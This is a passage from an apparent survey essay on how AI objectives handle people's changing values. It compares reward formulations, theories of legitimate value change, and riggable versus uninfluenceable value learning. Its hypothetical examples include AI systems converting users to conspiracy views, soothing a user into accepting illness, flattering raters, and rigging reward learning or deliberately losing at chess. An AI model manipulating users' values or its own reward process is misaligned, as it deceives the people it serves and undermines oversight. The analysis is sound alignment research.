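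An objective list theory of well-being that includes literacy explains the case more simply. The girl is worse off because she cannot read, and her contentment does not change that. On this view, adaptation is harmless in itself and may spare her some misery, but it makes her satisfaction poor evidence that she has what she needs.

### Three cases compared

The views disagree most clearly about three changes. In the first, someone gains a strong, easily satisfied desire that she did not want to have. In the second, a pill replaces a deep attachment with a desire that brings more satisfaction. In the third, someone stops longing for something she cannot get. The table leaves aside any pleasure or pain that the changes bring.

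| View | Adding a cheap desire | Replacing a deep desire | Removing a frustrated desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up desires (Heathwood) | Better off | Better off | Better off |
| Ranking whole lives (Parfit) | Better off only if she prefers the life with it | Better off only if she prefers the new life | Better off only if she prefers the life without it |
| Satisfying existing desires (Barry) | No benefit | Worse off if the old desire goes unmet | No benefit unless she wanted to lose it |
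| Avoiding frustration (Fehige) | No difference | Better off only if it reduces frustration | Better off |
| Fitting desires (*The Desire Machine*) | Better off only if its object is worth wanting | Depends on which objects are more worth wanting | No direct benefit |
| Objective list | No benefit unless it brings a listed good | Worse off if she loses more listed goods than she gains | No direct benefit |

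## Whose evaluation should count when values change

Alice's assistant failed by her first evaluation but did well by her last. Any theory that bases well-being on what a person wants must specify which of her wants count, and from which time. The designers of a maximiser have to decide this because the system needs a single score to maximise.

### When no policy suits every self

Carroll and colleagues treat a person in each of her cognitive states as a separate self, and begin with what each self would choose if it alone had a say. A policy is best for a self if it has the highest expected total score when that self scores every step, including steps at which the person is in a different cognitive state. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best for every self that the AI's choices could lead to.

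Bob's case is ambiguous because his natural self wants the AI never to show him conspiracy videos, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while his converted self wants it always to show them. A change of values does not always create this problem. For example, when a woman whose AI only books her dental appointments comes to prefer opera to jazz, the same policy can still be best for all her selves.

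Designers can't avoid the choice by writing one reward function that takes the person's state of mind as an input. Such a function would give the videos a low score when Bob is in his natural state and a high score when he is converted. But the step that converts him begins in one state and ends in the other, so someone still has to decide which state's score to use. The obvious answer is the state at the start of the step, but that gives the same real-time reward that led the AI to convert him.

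### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues test their objectives on several cases, including one adapted from Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has always wanted above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lived as a poet, he would hate it.

In the table, r_t(θ) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to what happens at step t. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end. The sums run over all H steps, and the AI maximises their expected value. Bob starts in his natural state, and Diana starts tired on her couch. The AI looks more than two steps ahead except under the myopic objective.

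| Objective | What the AI maximises | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t) | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final reward | Σ r_t(θ_H) | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Nudges her |
| Initial reward | Σ r_t(θ₀) | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) × r_t(θ) | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
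| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t), using only policies that leave the probabilities of her future states as they would be under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t), one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | Σ r_t(θ*), for one chosen state θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
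| ParetoUD | No sum; it looks for a policy that every self rates at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

The case for real-time reward is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. Final reward relies on hindsight because people's judgement tends to improve with time, but the person looking back may be someone the AI has produced. Natural Bob's horror at the first video at least counts towards real-time reward, whereas it is left out of final reward. An AI maximising final reward therefore converts him even over a single step, because he will then look back and score the video at 100, against 10 for doing nothing.

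Under final reward, the best policy pushes Derek to write at every step except the last. He hates the years of poetry, but his old ambition returns when the pushing ends, so he looks back on them with approval. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. People rate a reply after reading it, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by flattering them or hiding information from them.

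Myopic reward stops the AI from planning ahead, but the AI still does whatever the person's current self wants. It leaves natural Bob alone, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him the videos. It also pushes Derek into poetry, because he wants that today.

### Derek and the initial self

Initial reward still leads the AI to change Derek's values, even though it looks like the safest choice because the AI gains nothing just by giving someone new values. Derek's initial self scores a life of poetry highest, but living that life makes him hate it. The best policy under initial reward is therefore to make him a poet and keep pushing him to be one for as long as the AI runs.

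The poet scores each of these steps at −10. After a hundred steps, his total is −1,000 by his evaluation at each step, but the plan is still perfect by the evaluation he started with. Scores of −10,000 per step wouldn't change the plan's rating, because the objective doesn't include these scores.

A defender of initial reward could reply that people are entitled to sacrifice their happiness for art, and that Derek never expected to enjoy it. That would be a good reply if Derek still wanted to be a poet, but he no longer cares about that ambition and still has to write the poems.

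The designers could instead have the AI treat Derek's current self as the initial one each time it makes a new plan. It then stops pushing him towards poetry as soon as he dislikes being a poet. Once it stops, his ambition returns and the AI starts again, so he spends his life taking up poetry and dropping it.

### How initial reward locks people in

Derek's initial values lead the AI to change him, but initial values can also lead it to keep people as they are, which is called lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants. Under initial reward, the AI keeps showing him the videos. If he returns to his natural state, the AI converts him again, because it still uses his old score of 100 for showing the videos and ignores the −100 he would give it now.

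Lock-in can also prevent someone from discovering a new taste. In a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, a person and a robot make soup together, and doing a task makes the person enjoy it more. At first she cares about the team's score and delivering plates, but not about onions. If she puts one onion in a pot, she starts to like handling them, and may then deliver fewer plates than her initial self would want. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore stops her from reaching the pot, even when the onion would improve the team's score.

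Under real-time reward, the robot blocks the plates instead. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who enjoys handling onions has more to enjoy.

The lock-in may persist even if the AI relearns her values every few months. If it has kept her away from onions, she will report the same preferences as before, and the new data will seem to confirm the old.

Natural-shifts reward tries to avoid this by using the values a person would have had without the AI, so she can still outgrow her old tastes in the usual way. But Derek would have stayed ambitious if the AI had done nothing, so the AI still pushes him into poetry. Constrained real-time reward protects him by ruling out any policy that changes how his values are likely to develop. It also rules out a good therapist or an inspiring teacher, and in most of the examples the only policy left is to do nothing.

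Privileged reward gives one self the final say. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) does this for people who use a recommender. In its model, a reflective "system 2" decides whether to start an activity such as listening to music, and an impulsive "system 1" decides how long to continue. The paper treats system 2's preferences as the user's true interests. This is reasonable for someone who wants calm music while working but can't switch off a favourite singer, since the model assumes that her interests stay fixed during the session. It is harder to say which version of Derek is the true one. Some philosophers would privilege the values he would hold under ideal conditions, but then somebody has to work out what those values are.

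### When every self has a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing between selves. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total when self θ scores every step, and a self is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it could not improve for any self without making it worse for another. The idea comes from a condition in game theory that nobody in a deal should prefer to walk away.

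Their example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But both future selves agree that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD lets the AI encourage either career. It doesn't compare how strongly the two selves feel, so it doesn't need a common scale for their scores.

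Agreement of this sort is rare. Natural Bob vetoes the videos, and tired Diana vetoes the nudges that her energised self would welcome. Selves who never come to exist can also veto an action. Suppose Alice's assistant is only going to order the salad she asked for, but could instead have turned her into someone who can't bear vegetables. That self is reachable and would rather have no salad, so the order fails the test. ParetoUD therefore allows an AI to do less for people the better it is at changing them.

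Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no useful action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. This is good advice for a feed of conspiracy videos, but the lack of such an action would be a weak reason not to build an assistant that orders groceries.

Unanimous approval can also be too weak a requirement. In another of their examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. ParetoUD permits this, because each of his possible selves thinks that two units are better than one. Yet his score by his own evaluation at the time falls from −1 to −5, mostly because he is now anxious. The anxious Charlie prefers two units given that he is anxious, but ParetoUD does not check whether the extra water was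 worth the anxiety. Real-time reward includes the anxiety, so an AI maximising it would leave him alone.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Philosophers have studied similar choices that don't involve AI, such as whether to emigrate or have a child, where someone may expect her decision to change her values. According to Carroll and colleagues, Krister Bykvist thinks she should consider how each person she could become would evaluate the world they would be living in. This helps Derek, since the poet he could become would be miserable in his world, but it doesn't help Bob, because the converted Bob would be delighted with a world full of conspiracy videos.

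Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that a person facing such a decision should choose as if on behalf of a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. She values an outcome at

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where each U is the value that one of her selves in that outcome gives it, and the weights α sum to 1.

Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2022) applies this to governments that steer people's choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is acceptable if people would afterwards judge themselves better off. But the nudge may have changed the values they judge by. One fix is to require people's approval both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of that idea.

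Pettigrew shows how the repair can fail. Before deciding whether to adopt, a man values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers adopting both before and after, so the repair allows a nudge towards adopting. But if he stays childless, he keeps his old values and has a life he values at 120 rather than 12. He has the same problem as Charlie, whose selves also agree on a change that leaves him worse off.

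Weighting solves this case. Suppose the man gives his present self a weight of ¾ and his future self ¼. Adopting is then worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so the government should not nudge him.

The same weights can also favour an option that someone doesn't currently prefer. Another man values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 if he adopted. Adopting is then worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless. Pettigrew accepts that nudging him to adopt would be legitimate.

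Pettigrew thinks that no single set of weights is right for everybody, but that we should normally give every self some weight unless we find its values morally abhorrent. We may owe more weight to a past self who made sacrifices for us, or to a future self who will bear most of the consequences. We may give less weight to a future self in whom we barely recognise ourselves. An AI would have to infer these weights from what people say and do, but many people have never decided how much their future selves should count.

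The verdict also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. In an example from Pettigrew's book, a man assigns a value of 2 to adopting a girl called Sophie and 1 to not adopting her, and always will, so he should adopt. But Sophie might turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and as he learns more he will come to prize whichever he expects and dread the other. If he describes the two possibilities separately and weights his selves equally, adopting is worth 0 and he should not adopt. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail that none of the man's selves would care about anything further. This standard is hard to meet when an AI can create selves who care about new things.

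### When the AI chooses the selves

The prospective parent doesn't design the person he will become, but an AI might. With the same weights of ¾ and ¼, converting Bob is worth ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 100 = −50, which is worse than the 10 he gets from being left alone. But if the AI could make the converted Bob enthusiastic enough to score the videos at 400, converting him would be worth 25. Whatever fixed weight the future self has, enough enthusiasm on his part can outweigh the present self's objection.

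Capping every score at 100 would protect Bob, but not someone who objects less strongly. If a woman scores a change at 5 and being left alone at 10, converting her into someone who scores the change at 100 is worth almost 29.

Giving every year of life equal weight creates a different problem. If a fraction p of Bob's life is over, converting him for the rest of it is worth −100p + 100(1 − p), which exceeds 10 whenever p is below 0.45. The AI would convert the young and leave older people alone, because the young have more of their lives left to live with the new values. Pettigrew also concedes that making the weights sum to 1 may be implausible when outcomes contain different numbers of selves, for the same reason that ranking populations by average well-being is implausible. An AI whose decisions affect how long people live would constantly face such outcomes.

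Designers could give no weight to any self that the AI helped to create. That would exclude the evaluations of the converted Bob, but also those of the energised Diana and of a pupil who came to love chemistry because of an AI tutor. Weighting therefore works best when the selves would have developed without the AI, or when we have an independent reason to trust them.

### Does the difficulty come from the model?

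Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. They found faults in eight objectives but did not prove that no such solution exists. Their examples are very simple, but one example is enough to show that an objective isn't safe in every situation. The simplicity also helps their case in one respect, because their AI knows exactly what people value and how those values will change, while a real system would have to learn this and would make mistakes.

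The examples can't show how often each objective would fail in practice. Someone building only an exercise trainer could choose real-time reward and get the nudges that Diana may later be grateful for. A general assistant is harder to design because it may have to deal with people like both Bob and Diana. Their columns in the table are identical because their numbers are identical, so an assistant using any of the eight formulas would need more information about how the two cases differ to nudge her and leave him alone.

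Some of that information could come from meta-preferences, which the model omits. Diana might have hired the trainer to push her when she is tired, while Bob never asked anyone to change his politics. Designers could easily penalise unwanted changes, since the objectives that Carroll and colleagues allow can depend on the whole sequence of a person's states, but they would still have to find out which changes people don't want.

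Meta-preferences can change too. The economist David George argues that people's preferences usually change without their meta-preferences changing, which would give designers something stable to work from. This fits a smoker who still wishes she didn't want cigarettes. His argument is less reassuring if an AI can change both. If Alice first forbids any soothing and later approves of having been soothed, her meta-preferences conflict just as her preferences did.

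Only natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD use the inaction baseline, so choosing another baseline would not repair the other five objectives. For those three, the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If the site's default were clickbait, constrained real-time reward would require the AI to leave users disillusioned, because sparing them would make their values develop differently than they would have without the AI.

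Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people's preferences change too much to serve as the target for a general assistant, which should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Carroll and colleagues also take some comfort in people's ability to help one another without a theory of changing selves. A friend who drags Diana out for a run relies on knowing her rather than adding up her selves' scores, and he would think differently about her new enthusiasm if he had produced it by lying to her. The eight objectives treat a change the same way whether it came from argument or deceit, unless someone has already built the difference into the scores.

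## When a change of values is legitimate

Diana's friend may push her to go for a run, as long as he doesn't lie to get her to go. Designers need to explain this difference, because a rule against all influence on people's values would also forbid teaching and therapy.

In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to win users over to it. Some wanted to make their own decisions. Others feared bias, with complaints of both a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and a "white male eurocentric" one. A good teacher can meet the first objection by leaving pupils free to disagree.

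### Ammann's argument

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann starts from the premises that people's values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. She concludes that designers must make sure their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She calls this the value change problem.

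*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) defends the first premise by pointing out that people have limited minds and keep meeting things they have never considered. Someone who hears about artificial wombs for the first time has no settled view of them, and forming one adds to her values or alters them. A person may also replace an old value, as a meat-eater does when he decides that animals matter morally. She may come to value compassion as well as courage, or refine her idea of honesty from not saying false things to not misleading people.

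Ammann considers a change of values genuine only if it could have gone differently. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may come to support a strong state that keeps the peace, so her adult values were not already present in her as a child.

To show that some changes are legitimate and others are not, Ammann describes two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same value, so if Elsa's change is objectionable, the fault is in how she came to hold it. People also judge elections by their process when they call one fair despite disliking the winner.

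Ammann's criterion is self-determination, meaning how far the person drives the change and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, but the cult undermined Elsa's ability to stop. In a third case, a recommender keeps showing jazz videos to Finley, who becomes obsessed within weeks. Finley never set out to love jazz, and the platform profits from the obsession, but nobody used drugs or coercion. Ammann considers this case ambiguous, which is plausible but gives the recommender's designer no threshold to design around.

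The duty not to prevent legitimate changes of values rests partly on John Stuart Mill's argument that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable. An AI that locked in people's values would violate this duty even if they had chosen those values freely.

### Six cases

Other writers propose different criteria, and it is easiest to compare them on the same cases:

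- A pupil thinks poetry is a waste of time. His teacher reads poems with him and answers his objections, and by summer he loves it.
- Elsa joins the cult for company and comes to share its values.
- A man buys cigarettes despite the warning on the packet, becomes addicted and wishes he weren't.
- A woman chooses to have a child, and being a mother changes what she cares about.
- Alice makes a pact with her assistant that it will keep persuading her to value her health, even if she tells it to stop. Later she tells it to stop, and it carries on.
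- Alice's assistant instead soothes her until she no longer minds being ill, and she is glad that it did.

Most people would presumably accept the teacher and parenthood, and reject the cult, the addiction and the soothing. They might disagree about the pact, or accept it for a month but not for life.

| Criterion | Teacher | Cult | Addiction | Parenthood | Pact | Soothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
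| Earlier self approves | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Unclear | Allows | Forbids |
| Later self approves | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Forbids, until the persuasion works | Allows |
| Agrees with meta-preferences | Allows if the pupil is willing to be taught | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Earlier and later ones conflict | Earlier and later ones conflict |
| Openness about means | Allows | Forbids if the methods are secret | Allows | Allows | Allows | Forbids if the method is secret |
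| Reversibility | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows if her worry could return |
| Self-determination | Mostly allows | Forbids | Forbids | Mostly allows | Unclear | Forbids |
| Kanwal and Tran's conditions | Allows, compared with a human tutor | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids if the limit on influence is tight | Forbids, until the persuasion works | Forbids only if the limit on influence is tight |

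### Approval before and after

Requiring the earlier self's approval would rule out a teacher getting a pupil to like poetry, because the pupil never wanted to like it. It also gives no clear answer about parenthood, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that people learn from such an experience what it is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and that it changes their core preferences and goals. A woman can approve of having a child, but she cannot fully assess in advance the values motherhood will give her.

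Agnes Callard's account of aspiration suggests a weaker requirement. People often pursue something because they have what she calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel did not know what it was like to love jazz, but he had some reason to think it worth finding out, and he could check along the way whether he was right. The pupil had no such inkling at first, but a good teacher can give him one and let him test it.

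Approval by the later self has the opposite weakness, because whoever changes a person may also cause them to approve of the change. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) accepts that predicting whether one will later be glad is often a good way to decide what to do. For example, she should work on her paper tonight because tomorrow she will be glad she did. But she should not take a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and be delighted with them.

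This reasoning can mislead even when the later gladness is reasonable. Harman imagines a fourteen-year-old considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait, but she will also be glad if she does wait, so the same reasoning supports both choices. Harman's explanation is that a preference can be reasonable once someone has become a certain kind of person, even if it wasn't reasonable before.

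Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, applies the problem to decisions made for someone else. She retells a supposedly true story about an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Howard proposes comparing how the person would feel in each possible future and discounting any gladness that may be an adaptive preference, meaning one formed by making the best of fewer options. The boy would also have been glad if his legs had been left intact, and nobody could have attributed that gladness to adaptation. The father should therefore have left him alone.

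Howard's comparison also counts against soothing Alice, who would have been glad of help to get well. But it does little to justify the teacher, because without the lessons the pupil would still think poetry a waste of time and would not regret missing it. Howard accepts that the comparison is often inconclusive. When hearing parents decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, for example, the child might reasonably be glad either way. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same difficulty in law. The question of whether an intervention makes people better off by their own judgement may have no single answer when the choice would transform them.

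### Consent to the method

Some meta-preferences are about how a person's preferences change. Franklin and colleagues think people have strong reason to accept methods of change that serve their interests and goals, and to reject manipulative ones. On one account they discuss, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that blocking a change can also wrong someone. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that never suggested mushrooms would match his current taste but keep him from changing it. They propose that a recommender predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask permission before showing it. The nearest existing model is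 film classification, though it warns viewers about a film's contents, not about how the film will change them.

Asking permission does not help if the AI can also change people's meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might first alter which changes a user would accept, and then change her preferences with her permission.

A designer could require that each change in a person's meta-preferences be acceptable under those the person held just before it. Suppose a woman always accepts a shift of one point on a ten-point political scale. Nine acceptable shifts would take her from 1 to 10, though she would have refused a single shift of nine points. Checking every step against her original meta-preferences would prevent this, but she could then never outgrow them.

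Openness about the means is easier to check. Franklin and colleagues cite Ben Colburn's argument that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because it keeps people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. This explains what is wrong with subliminal messages, and it also applies to the persuasive chatbot in the experiment by Teng and colleagues. Participants could argue back, but they did not know the chatbot had secret instructions. But the smoker knew that cigarettes were addictive and became addicted anyway. Ashton and Franklin side with philosophers who think manipulation can work even on people who know about it and understand how it works.

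*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power an AI has over people's preferences, the stricter the requirements should be for disclosure, reversibility, reflective endorsement and the chance to contest its influence. A sliding scale makes sense, since a program that suggests recipes needs fewer safeguards than a constant companion. But reversibility can't be the only test, because it would forbid the lasting changes in values that come with parenthood. Reversibility also does little for Alice after the soothing, because she doesn't want to go back.

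### Five conditions on an AI

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas. Their system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that meet five conditions. Here θ_t stands for her preferences at time t, b_t for her beliefs, s_t for the situation in which she decides, and τ for the course of events up to a final time T.

- Inner coherence limits the conflict between the layers of her preferences, such as her cravings and her values: Σ γᵗ D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh. The factor γ can give less weight to conflict further in the future.
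- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she is with the course of events when she looks back on it: D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.
- Bounded influence limits Δ_t, the distance between her expected preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy. The total, Σ Δ_t, must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ_t may exceed δ_max.
- Epistemic integrity requires that, on average, the AI does not increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend: E[error(b_{t+1})] ≤ error(b_t). This does not cover moral disagreements.
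- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the AI to keep more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this.

Suppose Alice's assistant soothes her without telling her anything false. Her craving for burgers no longer conflicts with her concern for her health, so she becomes more coherent. She later endorses the change, and her factual beliefs are no less accurate. The empowerment condition matters most when the AI is unsure what she wants, and it has little reason to be unsure when she is content. The limit on influence is therefore her main protection.

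This limit, as Kanwal and Tran define it, has two faults. First, it counts the distance from the baseline again at every step, so a lasting change keeps using up the budget. If a tutor leaves a pupil 2 points fonder of poetry than he would otherwise have been, and we measure this monthly, the change uses 24 points a year even after the lessons end. Second, the limit compares only averages, so an AI that was equally likely to turn a moderate into a left-wing or a right-wing zealot might leave her average position unchanged and appear to have no influence. Designers could fix both faults by counting only new changes and comparing the whole range of likely outcomes.

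Choosing the baseline is a harder problem. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that "no intervention" is an unsuitable baseline for addiction, because helping a smoker quit would count as influence while leaving him addicted would not. They present their conditions as one possible set and leave others to choose the limits.

### How well self-determination holds up

Ammann's criterion comes closest to the usual judgements about the six cases. The pupil may have to attend the class, but he does the thinking and can remain unconvinced. The smoker chose his first cigarette but now struggles to stop. Alice cannot redirect the soothing if she doesn't notice it. The criterion can also allow changes that don't result from argument. For example, an antidepressant may change what a patient cares about, but she can choose to take it and can stop with her doctor's help.

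It works less well for changes that nobody can stop halfway. A mother cannot undo having a child, and Alice began the pact but cannot end it. Choosing to begin is not enough to make a change legitimate, since Elsa also chose to join the cult. A better distinction is that motherhood usually leaves a woman able to reflect on how it is changing her, whereas the cult attacks that ability. By this standard, Alice's pact would be easier to defend if the assistant had to use honest arguments and the pact had an end date.

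Self-determination also rules out some changes that might do great good. Pressing a button that made everyone peaceful would be illegitimate, because nobody else would have had any part in the change. Ammann accepts this consequence because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

People get their language, religion and first ambitions from others, so no values would be legitimate if they had to be entirely one's own work. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, suggests a more reasonable requirement. People often get the seed of a value from their family or culture and then adapt it to their own personality and circumstances. Nguyen objects when they instead adopt an outside standard unchanged and let it dominate their decisions, even if they do so willingly.

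This requirement is also easier to apply than a search for someone's true values. Sharma and colleagues told their classifier to look for value judgements that did not reflect a user's "authentic values", which a single conversation may not reveal. But their instructions also mentioned users who adopt the AI's confident moral verdicts without thinking critically, and a transcript can show that. The objection still has some force, because upbringing also shapes how people think critically. Someone raised in Elsa's cult might examine her values carefully, but by standards the cult had taught her.

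Another objection is that people's ultimate values never change, only their means of pursuing them. When Garry learns to love poetry, for example, he may just have found a new source of pleasure. Ammann replies that we can always invent some higher value that stayed the same, so the theory fits whatever happens. Saying that Garry seeks pleasure does not help us predict whether he will also come to like jazz.

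The theory would not make Alice safer, either. If pleasure were her only ultimate value, her concern for her health would have been a means to it, and the assistant would only have replaced one means with another. Someone who thinks that health is one of Alice's ultimate values can object to the soothing, but then the assistant has to find out which of her values are ultimate before it changes any.

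### Values that stop developing

An AI can also prevent legitimate changes without trying to keep anyone's values fixed. Building on Nguyen's work, Ammann argues that stating a value too precisely can stop people from developing it. She calls this value collapse. People notice what they value, and a precise measure narrows what they notice. For example, a student who aims for a high grade average attends to whatever earns marks, and may pay less attention to curiosity or civic duty. People usually discover what their stated goals leave out by coming across it, so narrower attention gives them less chance to correct those goals.

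Nguyen describes a couple, John and Shelley, who wore step-counting Fitbits on a long holiday in Europe. They would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners with a friend when they had not met their daily targets. He suspects they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

He finds a similar pattern in research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, choosing one often made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most seemed to assume the aim was to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

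AI could strengthen this effect by pursuing stated values more efficiently. Someone reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm needs a quality it never thought to list. An AI that sorts applications by the firm's written criteria may be better at finding people who meet them, but it will also reject everyone else more thoroughly, so the firm is less likely to learn that its criteria were incomplete. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies to suit a man's recorded tastes makes him less likely to discover that he likes something else, even if the record was accurate when the assistant made it.

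Neither Ammann nor Nguyen wants to abolish measurement. Grades make it possible to compare work in very different subjects, and a step count can help someone get fit. Nguyen advises stopping every few months to ask whether the count is serving the richer aim, such as feeling well and moving easily, and changing or dropping it if not. But people can lose sight of the richer aim without realising it. Nguyen describes an academic who now judges his articles by how often others cite them but still sincerely says that he values truth and wisdom, so a researcher who asked about his values would get the same answer as before.

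## Learning people's values without steering them

Developers usually teach an AI system what people want before deploying it. But an assistant that serves someone for years has to learn and act at the same time, because her values may change and she will keep facing new situations that nobody has asked her about. Its score then depends on answers she has yet to give. If it can influence those answers, it has an incentive to steer her towards the ones that are easiest to act on.

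Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the problem with an envelope. An AI told to maximise the goal that someone put in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what that goal is. But an AI told to maximise whatever goal the envelope will contain an hour from now can put an easy one in itself.

### Finding out or choosing

A process for learning values is riggable if the AI can push its expected result towards values it prefers. It is unriggable if nothing the AI does can change the expected result. It is uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts that the AI can discover but not alter.

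*Learning and manipulating learning*, a shorter account of the same work, explains the idea with a coin lying on a rock, which the AI hasn't seen yet. Suppose the AI will have one goal if the coin shows heads and another if it shows tails. The AI can learn its goal by looking at the coin, but planning to look doesn't change the probability of each goal, which is one half. If the AI can also pick up the coin and set it to heads, it can choose its goal while appearing to learn it.

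In the formal version, h is a complete history of what the AI does and observes, and the learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h). The AI chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h).

The AI's actions therefore affect both what happens and which reward functions score it. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R be the average reward function after history h. The process is unriggable if, from any point h_m that the AI might reach,

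Σ_h P(h | h_m, π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. It is uninfluenceable if each reward function has a fixed probability P(R | μ) in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the AI is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an AI that is only gathering evidence cannot expect the evidence to favour one conclusion.

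### The child and the parents

A child choosing between banking, worth 10, and medicine, worth 1, asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. The parents' likely answers determine whether the child can rig this process.

| What the child expects | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
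| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they recommend, and the child can learn it from either of them.

If the parents' answers are independent, the child still cannot expect to gain by choosing whom to ask, but sometimes no fact settles which career is right. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, without learning anything about the father's answer. Any fact about the family that settled the matter would therefore have to favour banking. But a child who asks the father becomes equally certain that medicine is right, so the same fact would have to favour medicine too.

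The child can rig the process even without knowing both answers in advance. If the child overhears that the father favours medicine but knows nothing about the mother's view, asking her is worth 5.5 and asking him is worth 1. An AI that starts out learning honestly could likewise become able to rig the process once it knows people well enough to predict their answers.

### Losing on purpose

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In the chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this goal without reversing which side it will play. Whether or not it does so, the probability that its goal will be a win for white is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses its goal, because losing is easier than winning.

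A test that checks only averages could miss something similar in people. Suppose half of a country's residents live by the sea and half in the mountains, and everyone would rather live in the other place. A drug that reversed everyone's preference would satisfy them all without moving anybody, and the number of people who prefer each place would stay the same.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history. Both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, but the uninfluenceable one may involve goals that nobody has. For the child whose parents answer independently, the constructed goal when both would say "banker" is one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical reward. The theorem therefore doesn't improve the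 chess agent's behaviour.

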